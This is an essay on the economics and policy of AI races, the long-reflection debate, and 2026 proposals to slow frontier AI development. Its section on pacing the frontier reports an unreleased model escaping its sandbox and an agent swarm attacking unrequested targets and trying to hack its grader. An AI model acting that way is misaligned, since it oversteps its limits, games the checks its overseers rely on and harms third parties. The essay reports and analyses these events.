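Two players can each deploy an AGI worth V at a cost of I. With probability p, it works, and the player who deployed it keeps a share 1 − S of the value while the follower gets S. Otherwise, both lose D. The leader expects

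(1 − S) × p × V − (1 − p) × D − I,

and the follower expects S × p × V − (1 − p) × D. The loss from a disaster is the same in both expressions, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S) × p).

Suppose deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each player 500. A player prefers to lead once the AGI is worth more than 12.5. At that value, the leader expects to lose 100, but would expect to lose just as much by following. Leading is profitable only if the AGI is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these two values, where a player deploys despite expecting a loss, the "suicide region". A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the AGI was worth 262.5. If a disaster would cost each player 1,000, the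 players would still deploy at 12.5, but the planner would wait until 512.5.

The players most worried about a disaster may be the most eager to deploy, if they trust their own precautions more than their rival's. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of working and its rival's has 70. If the player would lose 500 in a disaster, deploying first is worth an extra 500 × 0.1, or 50, because it replaces a more dangerous launch with a safer one. This player would deploy even if the AGI had no commercial value, losing 110 on average instead of 150. If it would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the extra incentive is 100. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their haste in roughly this way.

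Each player can believe that it's the more careful one, but at most one can be right. A player who fears a disaster but thinks both are equally competent has no extra incentive to hurry.

A more serious limitation is that Tan compares leading with following at the same date. The disaster cancels out of this comparison because Tan assumes the rival will deploy now if the player doesn't. If both would wait, or if one player's caution would delay the other by several years, the safer choice could avoid some of the danger, and the size of the danger would matter again. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation in which the players can still choose whether to race, and a large enough danger can make mutual restraint stable. The cancellation is therefore most plausible near the end of a race, when each side thinks the other is about to deploy.

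A regulator could make the players wait as long as the planner would by requiring a deposit that the leader forfeits if it deploys an unsafe AGI. Tan finds that the deposit would have to be twice what one player would lose in a disaster. Nobody could pay that for a disaster that threatened everyone, but in the example even a deposit of 100 would raise the value at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 37.5.

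Sharing the prize can also work, but the follower's share has to be large. In the example, giving the follower 30 per cent only raises the threshold to about 31. Reaching the planner's threshold takes a share of 48 per cent, or 49 per cent if a disaster would cost 1,000. A small share has little effect because the leader would still get enough more than the follower to justify a deployment cost of only 10.

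### Does a larger prize make sharing easier?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is more hopeful about rivals sharing the gains. He argues that if AI makes the world vastly richer, they will have less reason to fight over their shares. Half of an enormous gain would already give a country almost everything it could want, so trying to take the other half would mean risking everything for little more.

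The argument assumes that extra wealth is worth less to people as they get richer. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and each tenfold increase in a country's wealth is worth one point to it. The table shows what each country would gain by sharing equally or by taking everything. The last column gives the greatest risk a country should accept to be sure of taking everything, if failure would leave it no richer than today.

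| Growth in total wealth | Points for half | Points for everything | Greatest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.3 | 23% |
| 1,000 times | 3.0 | 3.3 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5% |

If failure could also kill everyone, the acceptable risk would be smaller still. A country in a real race also couldn't be sure of winning, which makes sharing look even better.

This also makes a small share more effective than it is in Tan's model, where the second billion dollars is worth as much as the first. Suppose total wealth grows 1,000 times and the winner promises a tenth of it to the loser. If the countries valued every dollar equally, the promise would only reduce enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model from 1 to 0.89. The chance of disaster for two teams that know nobody's skill would fall from 50 to 44 per cent. With the points in the table, the loser gets 2.3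 and the winner 3.3, so enmity falls to about 0.29, which is low enough for both of those teams to choose full safety. The promise is less effective if both teams know each other's skill, since the chance of disaster is then still 26 per cent.

### Power, rank and broken promises

Drexler's argument works best for things that people can have more of without leaving others with less, such as food, medicine and energy. But only one country can be the most powerful, however rich they all become. A government that wants to avoid domination may not care about a rival's offer of a tenth of the world's income. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. In the table above, a country that cared only about wealth would refuse such a risk once total wealth could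 grow 1,000-fold.

Rivals could share some kinds of power by running a joint project in which each had a veto. But the project would have to control the most capable systems, and each side would need to be sure that the other wasn't building a better one in secret.

The first country to build AGI might also gain less power than racers imagine. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it might not obtain a decisive strategic advantage over the others. If governments came to believe this, they would have less reason to race, even without an agreement to share the gains.

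A winner powerful enough to dominate everyone else is also powerful enough to break a promise to share the gains. In the example where the loser gets a tenth, both teams choose full safety only if they think the winner is at least 71 per cent likely to pay. If they think the likelihood is 50 per cent, the chance of disaster is about 23 per cent. OpenAI dropped its limit on investors' returns before any windfall arrived, which gives rivals a reason to be sceptical of promises that a company can revise by itself.

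Companies could make a promise to share the gains harder to break by exchanging shares in advance. If two competitors each owned half of the other, their owners would get the same amount whoever won. Competition authorities would have good reason to object, because the companies would also lose their incentive to compete on price. Countries may have no court that either side trusts to enforce ownership after one of them has won.

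Tan thinks monitoring can help keep rivals from rushing while both are far from AGI, because each can see that the other isn't about to deploy. Once AGI is close, monitoring might make them rush, since a country that sees its rival about to win could deploy an unsafe system first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the gains.

### Who has to receive a share

Whether sharing the gains slows a race depends on who receives them. In Gan's model, a winning lab ends up with four times as much as a losing one. If a government took half of every lab's wealth and gave it to the public, the winner would still have four times as much, and the labs would race just as fast. If the labs instead pooled half of the prize and divided it equally among themselves, the winner would have only twice as much as a loser. The race would last 29 months instead of 18, and the chance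 of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 49 per cent, although the public would receive nothing.

A progressive tax slightly narrows the gap between winner and loser because the winner pays a higher rate. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative schedule, a winner with profits of $2 trillion would keep about $1.79 trillion, and a loser with $500 billion would keep $496 billion. The winner would then have about 3.6 times as much as the loser, down from four times. Tan presents such clauses as a way to slow the race by guaranteeing something to the second mover, but that only works if the money goes to the rival or to people the rival cares about. An American company that gave its windfall to American charities would do little to reassure China.

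Sharing the gains with the public could even increase the speed. In the earlier example of a life-extending therapy, someone with a 1 in 100 chance of receiving it should want to wait 23 years, while someone certain to receive it should want to wait only 9.5. A credible promise of wide access would be fairer, but would also give more people a reason to support an earlier launch.

Making whoever deploys a dangerous system pay for the damage can slow developers without giving anyone a larger share of the gains. In Tan's model, a charge that everyone pays equally after a disaster wouldn't slow them, because it would cancel out just as the disaster itself does.

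Developers would also find it easier to agree on shares before they knew who was likely to win. Two labs with equal chances lose nothing on average by splitting the prize evenly, and both gain if the agreement lets them work more carefully. A lab that was a year ahead would be giving up money it expected to win, so it would agree only if it thought the race was so dangerous that a smaller share of a safer outcome was worth more.

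## Taking time to reflect before choices that cannot be undone

A lab that slows down to test its system is trying to avoid a technical mistake, but people can also be mistaken about what they want a technology for. Over the eighteenth century, slave traders learned to carry captives across the Atlantic with fewer deaths on board. They could have kept improving their ships without ever learning that the voyages themselves were wrong.

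The models of learning by waiting or by using a technology deal only with technical mistakes. In these models, planners already know what counts as damage and only have to find out whether it will happen. No trial in the models can reveal a mistake about what counts as damage. So anyone who suspects that today's values contain errors as serious as the acceptance of slavery has a separate reason to go slowly, at least before choices that later generations can't reverse.

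### The long reflection

Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed that humanity spend a very long time considering what is worth aiming at. *What is existential security* sets out Ord's plan from his book *The Precipice*. Humanity would first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It would then hold this "long reflection" while keeping its options open. It would commit itself to an irreversible project, such as settling other galaxies, only after that reflection.

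MacAskill describes a similar plan in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a critical essay, quotes him imagining people with far greater intelligence and technology than ours who wait tens of thousands of years before moving to the stars. In another passage, quoted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he says he was looking for an aim that people with very different values could share. Suggested lengths for the reflection range from centuries to millions of years, according to a list the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021).

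Ord explained his version further in a comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy. Ord would ideally allow thousands of years for reflection. He is wary of setting up a formal process, which might get stuck, and expects debate to continue through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, as it has for the past three thousand years. He wants the reflection to come before superintelligence. In the meantime, people would use narrower and safer tools, such as Wikipedia and programs that prove theorems.

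### What it costs to wait

The universe is expanding, and every year more galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. Reflecting for 10,000 years would therefore lose one part in 500,000 of what humanity could have reached, and reflecting for a million years would lose one part in 5,000.

On an impersonal view, the loss from such a delay is very small. If 10,000 years of thought improved humanity's use of the remaining galaxies by just 1 per cent, the gain would be 5,000 times the loss. Bostrom used the same reasoning in "Astronomical Waste" to justify long delays for the sake of survival.

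Besides losing galaxies, a long delay would expose humanity to existential risk. A risk of one in a million a year would add up to about 1 per cent over 10,000 years, which would cancel the whole improvement. At 0.1 per cent a year, roughly today's hazard in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, humanity would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting that long. Ord puts security first because of this risk.

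People now alive would lose much more. Nearly all of them would die in the first century, and if the reflection postponed superintelligence, they would lose any chance of the very long lives in Bostrom's models. For the person who wanted to wait 9.5 years, a launch in 1,000 years is no better than no launch at all. But their loss depends on what people postpone. Waiting to settle other galaxies would deprive people alive today of almost nothing, and it would still leave the largest and most permanent choice open. A shorter reflection, limited to choices like this one, could therefore suit both views.

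### Who would make everyone wait

Hanson argues that the plan would need a world power able to forbid change. Many small choices can add up to a change that is too expensive to reverse. No one decided that American suburbs should depend on cars, for example, but rebuilding them now would cost an enormous amount. To prevent every such change for centuries, somebody would have to control ordinary decisions worldwide.

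In the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord calls this a straw man. He and MacAskill would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. People could take even these steps once they had established that the risk was low, found a safer version or learned that the risk was unavoidable.

This answers the point about suburbs but not the point about enforcement. A single country that built a superintelligence could end the reflection for everyone else, so some authority would have to stop anyone from building one. It might be a treaty with inspectors instead of a world government, but it would have to last longer than almost any political institution has. And an authority strong enough to hold back the most powerful technologies for a thousand years might refuse to let the reflection end.

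The order of the plan also poses a difficulty. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Hanson and on an essay by Felix Stocker to argue that reaching safety involves choices the reflection was supposed to settle, so the two aren't separate stages. For instance, a government could reduce the risk of engineered diseases by monitoring everyone who might make one, but it could use the same system to find dissenters. People would have to decide how much liberty to give up for safety before reflecting on what liberty was worth.

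### Whether discussion is enough

Critics also doubt that people can learn much about values by discussing them without trying anything. One reader of Dai's essay gives the example of a school pupil who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years and finds in her first month as a doctor that she hates it. She was guessing about a life she did not know, and more thought at school might not have improved her guess. The reader suggests that society should move forward a little, see what happens and then deliberate about the next step.

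Ord's plan would still let people try out most new technologies and ways of living. But some choices can't be tested first. A country can try a voting system for ten years and then drop it, but a ten-year trial of a permanent constitution wouldn't show what permanence is like.

Dai worries that more time would not be enough, because people have no moral theory that works, are bad at philosophy without realising it, care a great deal about status and are easy to manipulate. People with these faults could think for a thousand years and still end up confidently wrong. He therefore calls for a "long self-correction", in which humanity tries to repair itself before it builds anything extremely powerful. He thinks humanity will be secure only near the end of this process, because until then overconfidence might lead people to stop too early.

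Ord sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He would still deal with the most urgent dangers first, and he expects that people could notice and avoid slower traps along the way. He is optimistic because of the moral progress made over the last three thousand years, even though often only a tiny number of people were free and able to think about these questions.

That record is weaker evidence if something other than reflection produced the progress. Another reader credits technology, arguing that rich people no longer need slaves to live comfortably and that television has made public figures behave better. If that is right, holding back technology might also hold back moral progress. But most historians think Britain's slave trade was still profitable when Britain banned it in 1807, so technology can't be the whole explanation.

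### A century in a decade

The long reflection assumes that humanity can stop at a safe point and think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what happens if AI compresses a hundred years of technological development into ten and humanity therefore can't stop.

Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI systems could do as much research as people, the AI systems' effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if trends in computing power and efficiency continued. At that rate, AI systems that did 1 per cent as much research as people would, two years later, be doing more than six times as much as people did at the start.

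Research also needs slow experiments and expensive equipment, so they expect drug development to accelerate less than mathematics. They still think a century's worth of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless countries agree to slow down, partly because rapid progress in some fields can make up for slow progress in others. That may be true of the total amount of progress, but the decisions people face also depend on which fields advance. Governments would find a century of progress in mathematics, with little new medicine or weaponry, much easier to handle.

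To show what such a decade would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

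If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, the same events would happen sooner. But people and many of their institutions would stay at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing at its usual rate while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Choices that could become permanent early

Mistakes made in such a hurry would matter less if later generations could correct them. The essay collection *Better Futures* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) quotes a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at some point if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that point and is much less uncertain after it. A locked-in feature can still change. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence, its government might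 change many times, but people could already have lost most of the futures they would have had under the other country.

AI could free rulers from depending on human soldiers and officials, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. It could also help a regime outlast its ruler, because people could store the values of its AI officials and copy them exactly, much as religions have preserved their scriptures. Two countries might use AI to enforce a treaty permanently, even if both came to regret it.

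MacAskill judges that about a third of the variation in how good the future could be will be settled this century, mostly through causes other than extinction or a takeover by AI. *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues that people can therefore do a great deal for the distant future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power last. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on technologies nobody has built, and because past regimes have often expected to last much longer than they did.

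Some of these choices could come before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country and would then control the more capable AI that followed, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. Early rules can also last by default. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967 and has hardly changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected important new agreements by around 2027.

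Space also shows why one country can't easily reflect alone. Ord's one part in five billion is the loss to humanity as a whole. If one country spent a century thinking while another claimed the nearest star systems, the first might lose nearly everything it hoped to reach, because settlers could probably defend a star system against latecomers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for the time being. Every country could then wait, and humanity would lose only the small fraction that Ord calculates.

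### How much of deliberation AI could speed up

If AI speeds up technological development, it might speed up reflection too. AI systems could check facts and arguments, forecast the effects of a policy and search for agreements that human negotiators would miss. Each side in a negotiation could also give its secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates would use them to bargain, report only the deal and delete everything else.

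Some early evidence suggests that talking to an AI can change minds for the better. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But the experiment tested beliefs about facts, so it doesn't show that AI can help people judge what is worth wanting. A system this persuasive may also be able to convince people of false beliefs. If people respond by distrusting all AI arguments, they will ignore the good ones too.

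Other parts of deliberation may not get much faster. In the invented example below, several governments take ten years to agree on rules for a new technology. AI makes their research 100 times faster and their bargaining ten times faster.

| Part of the decision | Time now | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Research and forecasting | 4 years | 2 weeks |
| Bargaining between governments | 2 years | 10 weeks |
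| An election, then a trial of the rules in one region | 4 years | 4 years |
| Total | 10 years | 4.2 years |

The governments now decide more than twice as fast. But if technology advances ten times as fast, as much will change in those 4.2 years as in 42 years at the old rate. The governments would fall further behind than before, even with excellent advice.

The four years in the third row would be hard to shorten. A country could hold elections more often, but voters would still need time to see how the last government's decisions turned out. A simulation might predict how the trial would affect prices or crime, but perhaps not how people would feel after living under the new rules for several years.

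Values shift partly because young people replace old ones, and a therapy that ended ageing may slow this change by leaving today's leaders and owners in place for centuries. MacAskill includes the first immortal beings in his list of events that could shape the future permanently. But people also change their minds. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose within every generation as well as from one generation to the next.

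Leaders might also reject good advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty or shared ideology. They might likewise prefer AI systems that flatter them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building useful tools early, training officials to use them and setting standards for how AI advisers behave, so that leaders have good advice before they face the hardest decisions.

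Some people conclude that the reflection should come after superintelligence. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers, and that it's worth waiting for better ones before making decisions of cosmic importance. That's a good reason to postpone permanent choices until AI improves, but not to hurry towards superintelligence, since the reflection would then begin only if people had survived building it and still controlled what it did. Ord wants to avoid that risk by reflecting first, while *For A Deep Reflection* argues that waiting for AI would lead to much better decisions. The two positions differ mainly on how dangerous the step to superintelligence is and how much progress people could make in their reflection without it.

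### A society that keeps good options open

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People can aim for viatopia without knowing what that future looks like, just as a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

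He contrasts this with aiming at a utopia and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. Most past utopias look dreadful to later generations. He thinks solving problems one at a time would give too little guidance if many huge ones arrived at once, and could lead people to choose quick gains at the expense of the long term. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes wealth, scientific knowledge, very little catastrophic risk, a wide choice of possible futures, and ways of making decisions that let better arguments win over time.

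The list doesn't determine how fast development should be. Faster development would bring wealth and knowledge sooner, while a slower pace might better protect the range of possible futures and leave more time to argue about them. A society that is already rich and very dangerous should presumably give more weight to safety, but people in a poor country could reasonably answer that they don't yet have the wealth on the list.

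### Who takes part

Reflection could last for centuries and still settle little if only a few people took part. Suppose one person in 1,000 has noticed a serious moral error. If ten people chosen at random decide the future, there's only a 1 per cent chance that any of them has noticed it. In a random group of 10,000, somebody almost certainly has. Real decision-makers aren't chosen at random, and people who seek power may share the same blind spots.

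Including more people wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse write that if there is a true morality, it would probably strike most people as very strange, as the importance of online privacy would have struck a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. They add that people might not act on it even if they understood it. If there is no true morality, there is little reason to expect people who start from different intuitions to agree. Two people could both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences are the happiest.

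They put more hope in bargaining. Suppose most people want comfortable lives in our own galaxy, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get almost everything they wanted. This could work even for a very small minority, as long as it had something to offer.

The distribution of wealth and power before a period of reflection affects its outcome. If a fast transition left nearly all wealth and power to the owners of a few AI companies, a minority without property or votes would have nothing to bargain with, however good its arguments were. The owners might also alone have access to the best AI advice, which would make it harder for anyone else to challenge their conclusions.

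People can also use bargaining power to do harm. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if harms count 100 times as much as benefits, a future in which people spent 1 per cent of all resources on carrying out the worst threats would be worse than nothing, even if they spent the rest well. Distributing power more widely would give more people a say, but it might also enable more of them to make threats, unless a legal system prevented it.

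*On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, questions how much say MacAskill would give people. It quotes his view that if values are going to be locked in anyway, we should push for ones that are open-minded and "morally exploratory". The critic finds this politically obtuse because it pays too little attention to conscience, and because the views of people now alive count for very little in MacAskill's overall position. A religious community that believes it already knows how to live might well refuse to treat its faith as one hypothesis among many. If others locked in open-mindedness without that community's consent, they would be permanently imposing their own values on it.

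MacAskill and Moorhouse see a chance for wide agreement on who should take part, but only for a limited time. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that kind of power from AI, those people will have more reason and more means to resist limits on it.

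## Slowing the most advanced systems while existing ones stay in use

People who want more time to test AI, find new work or argue about its purpose don't have to give up the AI they already use. If a government could stop companies from training stronger models, people would keep today's benefits while safety researchers caught up.

A frontier company divides the same pool of chips among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. Slowing the capability research frees some of those chips, so a decision to slow down is partly a decision about who gets them. Giving them to customers would bring benefits straight away, while safety researchers might use them to make later systems less dangerous for everyone.

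### From an open letter to a proposed law

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying them for signs of later dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

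In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The letter set no date for slowing down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

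Amodei's essay followed in September, giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over computers across the internet.

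He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do at banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though they would sometimes need government help to do so legally. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

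Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law for frontier companies in the United States. It would require them to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to submit their models to independent tests. The table compares the law's other main measures with what Anthropic has done voluntarily, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

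| Measure | What Amodei wants the law to require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Agreed in October to assessment by METR, a safety non-profit |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successors | Promised to wait 14 days |
| Limits on capability | No training or use beyond set thresholds unless safety improves to match | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January |

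No law enforces anything in the right-hand column. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He gives no values for the capability thresholds and would let a qualified agency set them. He wants binding rules because a single company that did not comply could endanger the public.

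OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal the same day. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they want to limit how far AI may surpass people, and that this limit could change over time. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Altman and Brockman think the first threshold should depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the system.

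Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would go beyond a slowdown and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

### Four ways to slow the frontier

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers more detailed options. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. If customers normally get 45 per cent of a company's computing power, as Gan assumes in a model discussed below, their share would more than double. They might see lower prices or higher usage limits, but no stronger models. Companies could partly evade the pause by preparing training data in advance, and their engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

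Another option is to set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish everything they did with the safety share. A company that secretly used this share for capability research would have to give the results to its competitors. But safety researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods, because publication would reveal them. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

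A government could instead require companies to use only older models for their own AI research, for instance those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public could then use a new model before the company's researchers did, which would give society some time to react to it. This rule would have the largest effect if AI were improving itself quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

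The last option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1 per cent a month. Companies could go faster if they made their systems safer. Per hour, this cap is about 14,000 times higher than the limit American aviation regulators set for catastrophic failure, which is one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project admits that the number is enormous but thinks companies might find even this limit extremely hard to meet.

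| Option | People using today's AI | Future benefits | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | More computing power, same models | No stronger models until the pause ends | Keep their sales, but rivals outside the rule can catch up |
| Minimum shares | More computing power, slowly improving models | Arrive later | Keep their sales and advance more slowly |
| Nine-month lag | Get new models before company researchers can use them | Arrive later, especially at high levels of capability | Lose the early use of their best models for research |
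| Risk cap | Little direct effect | Arrive later if assessors find the work too dangerous | Safer companies can move ahead |

The risk cap gives assessors a lot of discretion. Companies would press them for favourable estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares are harder to abuse because every company faces the same percentages, but they slow work that may be safe.

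### What a year of delay might achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates how much a delay could improve safety and what customers would lose. The model covers the same stage of development as Gan's racing model and uses the same full-speed assumptions of 18 months and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but it follows a single lab. The lab gives half its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and the rest to customers.

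The hazard at any moment is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the state risk of the current model, v is the speed at which capability rises, and k is the step risk of each unit of capability gained. S measures safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard, and the knowledge continues to protect later models.

A regulator wants to keep the hazard below about 4.9 per cent a month without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. The one-year limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American companies stopped. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the regulator allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Even if the lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them about 17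 months. The lab has 30 months, so the regulator can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as assumed in this calculation.

Gan then finds a policy that works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. For the first year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research. By the end of that year, its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half and put the rest into safety. At 69 per cent of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

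This policy greatly reduces risk, but it doesn't keep existing systems in use. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because most of the value comes later, when the models are much better and computing power is plentiful. People who needed the service in the first two years would get none of it.

Other policies in the model do. The lab could pause capability research for a year and move only the half of its computing power used for that research to safety research, so that customers keep their usual share. It could also avoid any delay and raise the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent by reducing the customers' share. The table compares these policies at the assumed level of productivity. The service losses for the one-year pause and all the figures for the larger safety share come from applying Gan's formulas.

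| Policy | Service to customers | Value lost over two years | Value lost over five years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Usual share, rapidly improving models | None | None | 75% |
| Larger safety share, no delay | Smaller share, rapidly improving models | 11% | 0.8% | 46% |
| One-year pause in capability research | Usual share and the same models for a year, then a larger share | 35% | 3.5% | 15% |
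| Cheapest policy found that keeps both promises | None for 7.5 months | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| All spare computing power used for safety | None for 30 months | 100% | 13% | 2% |

Most of the reduction in risk is possible without taking existing systems away from anyone. The one-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, and users of existing systems only have to wait longer for improvements. However, the pause breaks the monthly limit near the end of development, when the models are most dangerous. The larger safety share can provide some protection without slowing development, although today's customers get slower or more limited service.

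### How productive safety research is

The inputs to these calculations are judgements. One of them comes from the AI Futures Project, as do the figures for full speed. It guessed that a good system of risk caps might lower the danger to 40 per cent. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and calculates that, to produce this result, each month of safety research at the usual 5 per cent share would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this rate in a real laboratory.

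If safety research is half as productive, no policy can keep both of the regulator's promises. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can increase the danger because the lab operates hazardous models for longer. A version of the minimum shares that delays development by a year then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A lag on research models that causes the same delay raises it by 16.8 points because it adds time late in development, when the models are most dangerous. Moving computing power from customers to safety research wouldn't increase the danger, but customers would lose that computing power with no gain in safety.

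The benefit also depends on how dangerous development at full speed is. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent, the same formulas imply that the one-year pause would lower it to about 1 per cent. Customers would lose as much service as before, but the risk would fall by about 9 percentage points instead of 60. So people who agree about how a pause would affect safety research could still reasonably disagree about whether to have one.

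The AI Futures Project and Gan might also disagree about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when going too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with the research. In Gan's model, a one-year pause usually works best at the beginning, because the safety knowledge gained then protects everything that follows. This remains true even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The best time to start moves to about the ninth month only if half the early knowledge also becomes useless as models improve.

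The disagreement is therefore largely about whether lessons from weaker models apply to stronger ones. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that lessons from the models of 2023 mostly wouldn't have applied to stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, but neither he nor Gan can yet show how much of that knowledge will remain useful.

A monthly cap on risk can also leave the total risk high. If the hazard stayed at Gan's limit for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly higher than at full speed. The policies in the table do better because they stay well below the limit for most of the time. A government that wanted to limit the total risk could instead set a cap for the whole period.

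### How much the current proposals would slow development

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, based on the assumption that companies apply the waiting periods throughout AI's rapid improvement.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
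|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, the six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Unlike a waiting period, which applies to every new model, the postponement happens once, and other research continues during it. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

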